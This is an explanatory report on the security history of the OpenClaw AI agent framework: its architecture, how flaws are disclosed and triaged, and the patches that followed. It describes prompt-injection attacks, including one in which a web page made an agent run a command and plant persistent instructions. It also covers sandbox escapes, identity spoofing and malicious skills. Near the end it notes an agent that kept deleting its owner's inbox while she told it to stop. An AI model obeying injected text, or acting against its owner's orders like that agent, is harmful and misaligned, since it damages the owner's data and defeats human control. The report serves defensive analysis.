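# How open-source AI agent frameworks learn safety through public failure and patching

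## What a personal agent can reach, and how its flaws are reported and fixed

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework, a program that connects a large language model to a person's files, chat accounts and online services so that the model can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The owner installs it on a laptop, a spare desktop or a rented server, links it to a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and texts it requests like "find the March invoice", "move Thursday's appointment" or "warn me if the website goes down". The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and the owner can swap one model for another. The framework supplies the connections, the stored memory and the means of acting on a computer.

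Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot when it began to spread in January 2026. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a trademark complaint, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and then, within days, OpenClaw. Less than three months after the first commit (a saved change to the code), the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project had passed 330,000 stars by May 2026. A star is a bookmark, so star counts measure attention, not installations. The project's own usage figure is 4.5 million "new claws" a week, but OpenClaw did not explain what counts as one. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining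 OpenAI and, as Willison noted, that he planned to hand the project to an independent foundation. By August the foundation was an American non-profit with paid staff and OpenAI among its donors, and Steinberger still made the technical decisions.

### From a text message to a command

Suppose the owner asks the agent on Telegram to find last month's electricity bill and send their flatmate half the amount. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts of the program that such a request passes through. The first is a channel adapter, which is code written for one chat app. It checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, identifies which conversation the message belongs to and passes the message to the gateway.

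The gateway is a single long-running process that holds all the chat connections, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. It authenticates every program or device that connects to it, and it queues messages that belong to the same conversation so that two tasks do not interfere with each other.

Next the agent runtime, the component that manages the exchange with the model, assembles the text the model will receive. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this text contains the framework's base instructions, the instructions for any installed add-ons, and background files from the owner's workspace. The earlier conversation is also included. The model has no other knowledge of the owner or the machine. It then outputs either a plain reply or a tool call, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes as a structured request to run a particular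 tool with particular parameters. Here the first tool call might be a search of the documents folder.

The runtime checks the format of the parameters but not whether the action is wise. It can read a file or fetch a web page itself. For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), it sends the request back through the gateway to a process on the owner's machine. That process can check the command against a list of permitted commands and require the owner's approval before running it, but by default it does not require approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as an intentional choice for an agent that serves one trusted operator.

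The runtime adds the result of the tool call to the model's input, and the loop repeats. The runtime finds the bill, and another tool call sends a message to the flatmate. The model then produces a plain reply, which returns to Telegram by the same route as the request. The owner sees only the request and the reply, however many commands ran in between.

### What an installation holds

To do this work the framework needs standing access to a good deal of a person's life. A well-connected installation holds or can reach:

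- credentials for chat accounts such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord, which allow the agent to read and send messages there;
- API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, and tokens that open an online account without its password;
- mail and calendar, if the owner connects them, with the option that an incoming email sets the agent to work by itself;
- transcripts of past sessions, which OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* warns can contain private messages, pasted secrets, file contents and command output;
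- memory files, in which OpenClaw advises owners to keep durable facts, operating rules and the agent's personality;
- a web browser, along with any account that is signed in there;
- the camera, screen recording and location of phones and computers that the owner has paired with the gateway.

What an agent can reach through the browser depends on how the owner configures it. By default, OpenClaw uses a separate browser with its own profile. The owner can instead attach their everyday Chrome profile, and one of the two ways to do this works from a phone with nobody at the computer. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that the model can then reach whatever that profile is signed in to. For many people, that includes their bank, work and main email accounts.

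A chatbot in a browser tab returns text to a person, who decides whether to act on it. In an agent framework, the model's output is what Suwansathit and colleagues call a control signal, so a wrong sentence can cause the agent to delete a folder or email the wrong person before anyone has read it. The agent also keeps running between conversations, and its memory can carry a mistake or a planted instruction from one week into the next. Every restriction that would make the agent safer also removes something that people installed it for. For example, an agent that cannot open the mailbox cannot answer the mail.

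### Skills, allowlists, sandboxes and the boundaries between them

A skill is an add-on that tells an agent how to do a task, such as filing receipts in a particular accounting program. It contains written instructions, a description that helps the agent pick the right skill, and sometimes scripts and templates. People share skills through ClawHub, the project's public marketplace. The runtime adds a skill's instructions to the model's input and, as Suwansathit and colleagues point out, treats them as trusted. Installing a stranger's skill is therefore like letting that stranger give the agent instructions.

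An allowlist is a list of permitted senders or commands, and anything not on it is refused. If it contains only the owner's number, messages from other numbers never reach the model. By default, most of OpenClaw's chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message, and the gateway on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own machine. OpenClaw's *Security* describes these defaults and their exceptions, including the ready-made container images, which ship with the gateway open to other machines.

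A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. If a faulty clean-up script runs inside one, it may delete the sandbox's working copies but not the owner's photographs. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and when it is off, the tools run directly on the host machine. Even when it is on, the gateway stays outside it, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* acknowledges that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

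A trust boundary is a point where a system must check input from a less trusted source before acting on it. The channel adapter is at one such boundary because it must establish who sent a message before passing it on. Another is between the model and the owner's settings, because a model influenced by a stranger could otherwise switch off its own restrictions.

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that a model follows as if it were the user's instruction. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent summarising a web page finds hidden text telling it to disclose private information. A sender allowlist does not prevent this. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge in *Prompt injection* that an agent that takes messages only from its owner still reads web pages, attachments and mail that other people wrote.

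Newer models resist such text much better than older ones. The maintainers cite a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on models released in 2025, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But attempts are easy to repeat, and if each were independent, 200 attempts at a 0.5 percent success rate would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The maintainers also cite success rates above 80 percent against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. They advise owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit what it could then do.

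### The life of a reported flaw

Most software projects handle security flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developers privately and the public learns the details once a fix exists. OpenClaw does the same, and the process can go wrong at every stage.

OpenClaw asks people who find a flaw to report it privately to its security address and publish nothing until the project has fixed it, and offers public credit in return. Finders don't have to comply, and may instead publish the flaw at once, sell it or exploit it. Others post their concerns on OpenClaw's public issue tracker. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) collected 358 issues with a security label from that tracker and judged that 180 described a concrete concern. Of those, 43 were still open at the time of collection. The researchers did not test whether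 anyone could exploit the weaknesses, so 43 is not a count of unfixed vulnerabilities, but anyone could read the open issues and try to exploit what they described.

Maintainers then triage each report by reproducing the problem and deciding whether it is real. OpenClaw reported on its blog that it received 1,309 submissions between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about twelve a day. Maintainers had published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. A team handling that many reports can dismiss a genuine flaw or leave it waiting behind invalid ones.

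Triage also depends on what the project counts as a flaw. OpenClaw's maintainers close a report that prompt injection can steer the model without action unless the attack also gets past an authentication check, a policy or the sandbox. They do this because developers cannot patch a model's susceptibility to prompt injection the way they patch a faulty password check. But someone whose agent forwards private mail because of a sentence an attacker planted has still suffered a loss, and that loss may never appear in any count of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities.

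A flaw that passes triage receives a severity score. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10 and combines how an attacker could reach the flaw, what access they would need beforehand, and how much damage could follow. Scores of 9 and above count as critical. The score describes the flaw in general, not in any one person's set-up, and the finder who proposes it may want it high. In the conference talk *State of the Claw*, Steinberger argued that a score without context does not establish that anyone can exploit a flaw. According to the project, by the end of April maintainers had published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical and closed the other 95.

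Context can also keep a severity rating high. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces an advisory about changes that an agent could make to the gateway's own settings. Only the owner's agent could reach the weak point, which would normally lower the rating. The maintainers kept it at high, reasoning that the model is not a trusted party and that the faulty check was the boundary between the model and the owner's configuration.

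OpenClaw's developers patched that flaw in version 2026.4.23. The software had relied on a denylist of settings that the agent must not change, which protected only the settings the developers had thought to include. They replaced it with a short allowlist of settings that the agent may change, and the gateway now refuses changes to any others. This is a better repair than adding another item to the denylist because it also covers settings that nobody has thought of yet. A hurried patch may close the reported route but leave a similar one open, or it may break a feature and give owners who depend on it a reason to stay on the old version.

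Once a fixed version is available, the project publishes a security advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. A typical advisory, dated 13 March and reproduced in GitLab's advisory database as *GHSA-vmhq-cqm9-6p7q* (2026), describes a flaw that let users with ordinary write permission save browser-profile changes that OpenClaw reserves for administrators. It points readers to release 2026.3.11. Publishing an advisory alerts owners and attackers at the same time, but attackers may learn of the flaw earlier because anyone watching an open-source repository can see the corrected code before the advisory appears.

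The flaw may also receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. The number lets scanning software, news reports and developers refer to the same flaw without confusion. Not every advisory gets a number, and some numbers arrive late, so an administrator whose scanner checks only for CVE numbers can miss a flaw that the project has already announced.

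These steps protect owners only once they install the new version. A company may have staff to do that, but a person who set up an agent one weekend may never see the advisory, or may be running a modified copy that somebody else maintains and updates slowly. Updating also doesn't undo earlier damage. If an intruder has copied an API key, the key keeps working after the patch until the owner cancels and replaces it.

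OpenClaw's developers have gone through this cycle of release, public failure and rapid repair hundreds of times while people were already using the program with their real accounts. People disagree about whether the cycle is an adequate way to make software safe when it holds a person's email, messages and credentials. The public-hardening view is that open code, public reports and fast fixes make such agents safe enough over time. The redesign view is that fixing bugs one at a time leaves their causes in place, so the architecture and default settings must change. The restriction view is that nobody should give such agents broad access until their developers have shown them to be safe.

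## What failed in public at OpenClaw, and what the project changed

OpenClaw's first large security change came before the reports that damaged the project's reputation. Until early January 2026, an agent could take orders from anyone who found it if its owner had not set up an allowlist, and bots on Telegram were especially easy to find. Version 2026.1.8 made pairing codes the default on six messaging services, and owners who wanted the old behaviour had to turn it back on. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) told owners to update as soon as possible.

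Pairing controls who may write to the agent through a chat app. It came about two and a half weeks before the exposed gateways made news that same month, so it was not a response to that news. It also doesn't restrict who may connect to the gateway, where a visitor can read the settings and give the agent orders directly.

### The exposed gateways

MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that keeps the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates the gateway reports to 25 January. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the public internet. He could use them to reach the credentials of connected applications and to give an agent instructions as if he owned it. This access was enough to gain full control of the container the agent ran in.

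Owners were partly responsible for this. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* points out that, for reaching the gateway from another machine, the documentation recommended a safer method than opening it to the internet. Many people ignored the recommendation, and Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines, counted 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January.

The software was also at fault. Many people who run a service on a rented server put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them on. The gateway gave special trust to connections from its own machine, so if it hadn't been configured for the proxy, it could treat a stranger as a local user. In *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, orlyjamie and Steinberger corrected the check and added instructions for setting up a proxy safely. Orlyjamie is apparently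 the GitHub name of O'Reilly, who reported the problem.

A broader change reached users on 30 January, five days after MITRE's date for the reports. The release notes for version 2026.1.29 list the removal of the setting that let a gateway run without authentication (OpenClaw, 2026). A gateway now needed a token, a password, or an identity supplied by Tailscale, a private networking service, and the set-up program no longer offered "off" as a choice. Unlike the corrected check alone, this change protected owners who had never heard of a reverse proxy.

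Besides removing one unsafe option, the same release added another, a setting labelled dangerous that switches off the control page's check on connecting devices. It also added a warning for owners who use the setting. The project seems to have been willing to keep risky options as long as nobody could end up with them by accident.

### Three releases in four days

Version 2026.1.29 also fixed CVE-2026-25253, the first OpenClaw flaw with a CVE number to get wide attention. The control page accepted a gateway address from outside without checking it, and sent the owner's access token to that address. An owner who clicked a malicious link could therefore give an attacker control of the agent and, through it, the computer. Closing the gateway to other machines did not prevent this, because the owner's browser made the connection. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of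 8.8 out of 10.

Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the flaw in late January, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). The fixed version came out on 30 January, so the repair took days at most. The advisory followed on 2 February, which gave owners three days to update before the details were public. Few of them can have known to hurry, because the release notes for 2026.1.29 list well over a hundred items and none describes this flaw. Projects often leave out such details to avoid alerting attackers, but a careful owner who reads about a new name for the program and some Telegram improvements may then put off updating for several days.

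The same release fixed CVE-2026-24763, a command-injection flaw in which the software built a system command from text it had not properly checked. A logged-in user could use it to influence what ran inside OpenClaw's Docker sandbox. That is a narrower danger than a link anybody might click, but the flaw was in a feature that owners turn on for protection.

Two more releases followed, on 31 January and 2 February. In the notes for the three releases, the developers labelled thirteen fixes as security fixes. Some stopped the software from reading files outside the folders it was meant to use. Another enforced an allowlist on the streaming service Twitch, where people who were not on the list had been able to reach the agent. The 31 January release restricted the file locations that the program would accept when it handled media, and the 2 February release restricted them again. The second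 restriction suggests that the first was incomplete, as usually happens when developers patch this quickly.

The next version, 2026.2.2, fixed a flaw that let a program connecting to the gateway skip the check on its device's identity. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8, higher than any of those above. The catalogue entry appeared on 5 March, about a month after the fix, so an administrator who relied on the catalogue would have run a critically flawed gateway for all of February.

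One failure from the same week did not end in a patch of this sort. MITRE records that on 3 February researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, used prompt injection from a web page to make an OpenClaw agent run a command. The command left instructions that the agent kept reading in later sessions, so an attacker could keep directing it. A day earlier, version 2026.2.1 had strengthened the markings that separate web content from the owner's instructions and added safety guidance to the text every model receives. MITRE mostly recommended limiting the agent by restricting the tools it can use while it handles untrusted text and having a person approve its more dangerous actions.

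### Moltbook

By the end of January, many OpenClaw owners had also connected their agents to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched it a few days earlier. Moltbook had its own code, and Steinberger's project did not run it.

Over the weekend of 31 January, O'Reilly and researchers at the security company Wiz independently found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone who knew where to look. It held about 1.5 million agent keys, and anyone with a key could post as the agent it belonged to. It also held about 35,000 email addresses, as well as private messages between agents. Moltbook closed the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. The fix was to switch on access controls that the database software already had.

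No OpenClaw release could have prevented this, because a copy of the agent's Moltbook key was stored on someone else's server. An owner with a fully updated gateway, a strong password and pairing switched on still lost control of their agent's account. Other agents were also at risk. Agents read each other's posts on Moltbook, so a stranger posting under a well-known agent's name could put text in front of many models at once.

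### The promises of 7 February

With its reputation damaged, OpenClaw announced on 7 February that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, would check the skills on ClawHub. In the same post, the project promised "in the coming days" a threat model, a public security roadmap, details of an audit of the whole codebase, and a formal process, with defined response times, for reporting flaws. It also named O'Reilly as lead security adviser.

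O'Reilly had published findings against OpenClaw before he joined the project. He found the exposed gateways, and 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reported that he had placed a harmless but booby-trapped skill on the marketplace in late January to show how easily one could spread. His appointment came less than two weeks after the gateway reports. It is sensible to hire a critic who already knows the weak points, and he had been sending in fixes since January. But his later judgements of OpenClaw's security come from inside the project.

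The project has kept some of its promises better than others. OpenClaw's documentation includes a threat model, which describes who might attack an installation and how. It uses MITRE's ATLAS catalogue as its framework and is a draft from early February, so the project kept this promise more or less on time.

There is less evidence about the roadmap. According to the personal blog jcmunera.pages.dev, the project keeps a public list of planned security work on its issue tracker, which is good because plans nobody can see tend to be delayed. The blog does not show how much of the list the developers have completed.

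OpenClaw had part of the reporting process in place before promising it in the February post. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists a written policy for reporting flaws under version 2026.1.14-1, from mid-January. The February post added the commitment to response times. Steinberger's account of the hardening up to the end of April describes in some detail how maintainers sort reports, but gives no deadline for answering one. It also presents no findings from the promised audit, for which the February post had named neither an auditor nor a date.

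The project delivered the threat model and probably the roadmap. It also had a reporting process, but there is no clear evidence that the process included response times, which would be its most useful part. Someone who reports a vulnerability and hears nothing for weeks has a good reason to publish it. It is unclear whether the project published the details of that audit.

### How the project changed its working methods

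The project changed its daily work more than the February post had announced. Steinberger initially made every release alone. He says in OpenClaw's review of that period that a second foundation employee now shares the job, and that each release runs from a script and needs a sign-off. Automated tests now run the agent through whole tasks for every proposed code change, whereas previously they ran only when somebody's laptop was free. Scanners check code for weaknesses before maintainers accept it.

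Because so many reports were coming in, the maintainers also expanded the January reporting policy into a written trust model, which they could point to when closing weak reports. Steinberger writes that everyone used to stop work for a security advisory, and that this routine breaks down when there are fifteen a day.

They also moved functions out of the core program into plugins, separate pieces of code that owners install only if they need them. Owners who don't install a plugin don't run its code or the outside packages it depends on. This reduces the number of people exposed to a feature's flaws, but does little for those who install the plugin, because OpenClaw treats installed plugins as trusted.

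Steinberger acknowledges that the hardening stopped some features from working for people with a single computer at home. The developers tightened allowlists and shipped quickly "even when fast hurt". He says most of the work addressed threats from several people sharing an installation, which most owners never face.

### Claw Chain

The new routine had a hard test in April. Vladimir Tokarev, a researcher at Cyera, which sells software that tracks where companies keep sensitive data, found four flaws in the parts of OpenClaw meant to contain an agent. Cyera called them Claw Chain because it considered them more damaging together than separately.

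Two of the flaws were race conditions in OpenClaw's connection to OpenShell, a sandbox. The software checked that a file was inside the sandbox and then opened it in a separate step, so an attacker could change what the software would open between the two steps. One flaw allowed reading outside the sandbox and the other allowed writing. A third flaw let a command pass the allowlist check and still reveal secrets such as API keys. The fourth was that part of the runtime accepted a program's own statement that it was acting for the owner.

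According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, the company reported the flaws privately on 22 April, and the maintainers merged fixes and published four advisories on 23 April. The project's advisory for the writing flaw, reproduced as OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), gives the fixed version as 2026.4.22, which looks a day too early. That version probably reached the update feed on 23 April, since 2026.1.29, 2026.1.30 and 2026.2.1 each appeared there the day after the date in their name. If so, both accounts are right and the repair took about one day.

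The developers fixed the four flaws very quickly, and the work doesn't look careless. For the writing flaw, they made the software check a file's real location and refuse to write outside the sandbox's folder, and they added a test to catch the flaw if it returned. For the identity flaw, they stopped accepting the program's claim and had the server issue separate tokens, so a program can no longer promote itself. The Hacker News (2026) confirms that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four.

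Public notice of the flaws came well after the fix. GitHub's reviewed advisory database, which many scanning tools use, listed the writing flaw on 4 May, and its CVE entry appeared on 6 May. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) announced the findings to the general public on 15 May, 22 days after the patch. Owners who updated routinely were safe well before then, but those who waited for news coverage had run flawed software for three weeks while attackers could study the published fix.

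The writing flaw also shows that a severity score is a limited guide to how serious a flaw is. Cyera rated it 9.6 (critical), the project's advisory gives 5.3 (medium), and OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gives 8.4. Some of the difference comes from the use of two versions of the scoring system, but even on the newer version the advisory gives 6.0 and the CVE record 8.4. The advisory treats the attack as difficult and counts only damage to OpenClaw itself, while the CVE record treats the attack as easy and also counts damage to the rest of the machine.

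OpenClaw is probably right that an attack that depends on hitting a brief interval is harder than one that works every time, and Cyera is probably right that a flaw that lets an agent write outside the sandbox threatens the machine around it. Both also had something to gain from their numbers, since Cyera sells protection against this sort of problem and OpenClaw's maintainers were tired of alarming headlines.

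Three of the four flaws affected only people who had turned on a protective feature, either the OpenShell sandbox or the command allowlist. Owners who had turned on neither avoided these flaws only because they had no such protection to bypass, and the agent could already read and write their files. A long list of sandbox flaws can therefore mean that researchers are testing the sandbox, and it does not show how many owners use one.

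### A mistake that kept returning

In several of these failures, the software made the same error of accepting a claim about who was connecting without verifying it. In January the gateway could mistake a stranger behind a proxy for a local user. A test release at the end of March, described by OpenClaw (2026), stopped the gateway from automatically accepting certain callers on its own machine and required them to present the token. In April the program described earlier could claim to be the owner's. On 2 July the project disclosed another proxy flaw, recorded in GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026), that let a program on the same machine forge the identity details that only a trusted proxy should supply.

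The danger shrank from one case to the next. Anyone on the internet could exploit the January mistake. The April flaw required a program that was already running on the machine and had already authenticated, and the July flaw required local access plus a particular arrangement of proxy and gateway. This trend is consistent with public reports gradually reducing the problem. But each repair covered only one path into the gateway, and for half a year researchers kept finding other paths that relied on the same assumption. To end the series, developers would have to change the design so that the software verifies the identity of every connection in the same way.

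### Patches, defaults and procedures

The project responded with code patches, changed defaults and changed procedures. A code patch corrects a check that gave the wrong answer. A changed default alters what the software does when its owner hasn't chosen a setting. A changed procedure alters how people on the project handle reports, test code or release it. The table leaves out Moltbook, which OpenClaw could not fix.

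| Kind | When (2026) | What had gone wrong | What the project changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | Late January | Gateway could mistake visitors behind a proxy for local users | Corrected the check |
| Code patch | 30 January | Control page could give away the access token (CVE-2026-25253) | Fixed in 2026.1.29 |
| Code patch | 30 January | Command injection in the Docker sandbox (CVE-2026-24763) | Fixed in 2026.1.29 |
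| Code patch | 31 January and 2 February | Software could read files outside permitted folders | Restricted file locations, twice |
| Code patch | Early February | Gateway could skip the device check (CVE-2026-28472) | Fixed in 2026.2.2 |
| Code patch | 23 April | Claw Chain | Four fixes in 2026.4.22 |
| Code patch | Late April | Agent could alter protected gateway settings | Replaced a denylist with an allowlist in 2026.4.23 |
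| Code patch | July | Local programs could forge a proxy's identity details | Published an advisory for affected versions |
| Changed default | Early January | Strangers could message an agent | Pairing codes for unknown senders |
| Changed default | 30 January | Gateways ran without a password | Removed that option |
| Changed default | 30 January | Installations revealed details about themselves on local networks | Reduced what they announce |
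| Changed default | End of March | Add-ons installed despite serious scan warnings | Installation stops unless the owner overrides it (test release) |
| Changed procedure | 7 February | Malicious skills on ClawHub | VirusTotal scans |
| Changed procedure | 7 February | Public criticism of the project's security | Appointed O'Reilly as adviser |
| Changed procedure | By the end of April | Too many reports to examine | Written trust model and automated sorting |
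| Changed procedure | By the end of April | One person made all releases | Second releaser, sign-offs, tests on every change |

Most of the changes were code patches, and their share is larger than the table suggests because it lists only the prominent ones. Between 30 January and 2 February, the developers labelled thirteen changes as security fixes. Two changed a default, and the rest corrected or tightened particular pieces of code, a test or a dependency. The project had published hundreds of advisories by the end of April, and most describe similarly narrow flaws. None records an accident in which the software worked as designed, such as the one in February when an agent began deleting its owner's inbox while she was telling it to stop.

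The number of changes is a poor measure of their effect, though. Removing the option to run a gateway without a password probably protected more people than any ten patches to obscure features, because it covered every updated installation and owners only had to set a password.

Nearly all the defaults that changed govern who may message the agent, who may connect to the gateway, or which add-ons may be installed. The settings that govern what an agent may do once a message has reached the model changed much less. The main exception is the April allowlist for the gateway's own settings. Command approval and the sandbox were still optional when OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August.

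## The view that openness made OpenClaw safer

Steinberger himself made the fullest case for the public-hardening view in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw blog. He concedes that a program that runs tools, holds credentials and installs plugins is never safe by default, but he writes, "Open is how we get to safe at all." He argues that open code brought OpenClaw much more scrutiny than a young program usually gets, and that the scrutiny led to fixes. Companies that had come to depend on the program then helped to secure it.

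Vincent Koc's path into the project shows how this can work. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Stanislav Fort checked the credits on all 73 advisories OpenClaw had published by mid-February. The GitHub user vincentkoc was credited on nine, more than anyone except Fort's own security company, AISLE. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Koc recalls that he turned to security because Steinberger had been ignoring him. By July he was the foundation's chief architect. He could read OpenClaw's code before he joined, whereas a company with closed code would have had to hire him first.

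### Many eyes

The general argument is almost thirty years older than OpenClaw. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond tried to explain why the operating system Linux worked so well even though thousands of part-time volunteers had written it over the internet. He proposed that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

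Raymond reasons that people know different things and use a program in different ways, so a bug that would keep one expert busy for weeks may be easy for somebody else. The people searching don't need to coordinate with each other as long as they can reach a core group, typically one to three developers.

He also explained how a small group of developers could cope with so many contributors. Anyone who had used the software, learned how it worked and produced a plausible fix probably had something useful to offer. Because contributors could read the code, they could point to the faulty line instead of only describing a symptom, which was all an ordinary user could do.

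At OpenClaw in 2026, understanding a reported bug was often harder than finding one, the reverse of what Torvalds had told Raymond. Anyone can now ask a language model to look for flaws in a program they have never run, and the report may name real functions but describe nothing an attacker could use. Because it looks like the work of Raymond's knowledgeable volunteer, a maintainer has to investigate it before dismissing it.

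### What 1,309 reports amounted to

Steinberger's figures cover 10 January to 30 April 2026. The last row of the table shows the totals minus the critical reports.

| Reports | Received | Published as advisories | Closed as invalid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,309 | 535 (40.9%) | 746 (57.0%) | 28 (2.1%) |
| Rated critical | 109 | 14 (12.8%) | 95 (87.2%) | 0 |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43.4%) | 651 (54.3%) | 28 (2.3%) |

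Steinberger concludes that the closer a report is to "critical", the more likely it is to be nonsense. But some of the gap may arise because GitHub shows each report's current rating. A report that maintainers accept but downgrade no longer counts as critical, while one they reject probably keeps the rating its finder chose. For example, Cyera rated a sandbox flaw it found as critical, but OpenClaw published it as medium. The share of alarming reports that described a real problem is therefore probably higher than 12.8 percent.

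The overall share of valid reports is high for an open-source project. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5 percent of that year's security reports to curl had proved genuine and about 20 percent were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports. Curl was receiving about two reports a week, and OpenClaw later received more than eighty a week.

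OpenClaw's reporters were thus right roughly eight times as often as curl's, most likely because a program a few months old has more easily found flaws than one that experts have examined for decades. The 535 advisories are good evidence that scrutiny worked, and also evidence that the code was in poor shape when people first connected it to their email.

Even with that success rate, triage was a heavy load for the maintainers. If reproducing and judging a report takes an hour, twelve reports a day require twelve hours of skilled work before anyone writes a fix, and nearly seven of those hours go to reports that come to nothing. More people reporting problems make the queue longer without adding anyone who can clear it. How fast the software improves then depends on triage rather than discovery.

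Starting with the reports labeled "critical" doesn't help maintainers much, since they had to read about eight of them for each one they published as critical. Stenberg points out in slides from 2026 that a language model can produce a report with almost no effort, while a security issue takes priority over all other work in a project. A false alarm therefore delays both ordinary repairs and real security fixes.

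Stenberg tried several remedies at curl, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public worked somewhat better. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

OpenClaw could not copy that last step because it had never offered payment. The people reporting flaws wanted reputation, and Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". He wants researchers to earn more credit for finding and fixing a flaw than for filing a report with a frightening title. This is sensible because a report with a working fix saves time for the maintainers, who have the least to spare.

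Another approach is to have somebody else check the findings first. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a similar programme with OpenAI, in which the security firm's engineers review findings before maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* adds that these engineers help write patches and tests.

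That extra help matters because even a genuine report doesn't make software safer until somebody fixes the code. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after seven months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws with AI, a researcher counted 217 fixed vulnerabilities out of thousands reported.

### Who decides what counts as a flaw

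OpenClaw responded to the flood of reports mainly with a written trust model, which the maintainers keep in SECURITY.md in the code repository. Steinberger calls it a triage tool. In February, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* already required each report to include steps to reproduce the flaw and a demonstration of its effect. Later versions also described in detail what the project considers an attack.

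The file relies on OpenClaw's single-operator model, which assumes that each agent serves one trusted person and that anyone sharing the agent shares that person's access. A valid report must show that somebody got past a boundary such as a login check, an allowlist or the sandbox. It is a violation if a stranger evades the allowlist and has the agent read out the owner's files, but OpenClaw considers it expected behaviour if a colleague whom the owner put on the allowlist does the same.

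Many rejected reports clearly fail this test. Steinberger's examples include reports that an agent runs commands and that someone who already has the owner's token can do harm with it. Maintainers are right to close these, since an agent that could not run commands would be of little use.

OpenClaw's trust model doesn't always work in the project's favour. In July the project published an advisory, reproduced as GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), about a feature through which the language model could send the gateway's credentials to the wrong place. The maintainers acknowledged the flaw but said they still trust authenticated operators and installed plugins.

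One objection is that a project that defines its own boundaries also decides what counts as a flaw. If a sentence planted in a web page leads the agent to run a destructive command, a report about it is invalid under OpenClaw's rules, because by default there is no approval check to bypass. Steinberger doesn't say how many of the 746 closed reports were of this kind and how many were nonsense. The 57 percent figure therefore shows only how often reports fell outside OpenClaw's rules, not how often the reporters were wrong about a danger.

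The rules have also changed over time. An early version of OpenClaw's policy excluded exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and prompt injection. A later version has a longer list of exclusions, which includes attacks that require write access to the agent's memory files. However, the project has relaxed its initial blanket exclusion of prompt injection.

The exclusion for internet exposure is awkward given what happened in January, when news that owners were leaving their gateways open preceded the removal of the no-password option. A report of open gateways would now be out of scope unless it also showed a bypass.

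OpenClaw's documentation, as saved in May, described a personal assistant for a single user. By July, OpenClaw also supported a team whose members trust each other. On a shared gateway, an agent running outside the sandbox can by default read every other user's session transcripts, and the maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability on its own. Colleagues who trust each other with the company calendar may not expect to share their transcripts too.

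In the project's defence, all developers have to decide whom their software trusts, and OpenClaw has published its decision in SECURITY.md. A researcher can dispute the rejection of a report by pointing to the rule, and a careful owner can find out what the software will not protect. Steinberger relies on the same trust model when he dismisses *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper on attacks against OpenClaw agents, because it used shared agents with guardrails switched off. SECURITY.md works well for sorting reports, but it is a poor guide to how safe most owners are.

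Owners also press for looser settings. The maintainers told GitHub that tighter limits on the agent's workspace had drawn complaints from users, while looser limits risked security incidents. Public feedback can therefore make a default either stricter or looser.

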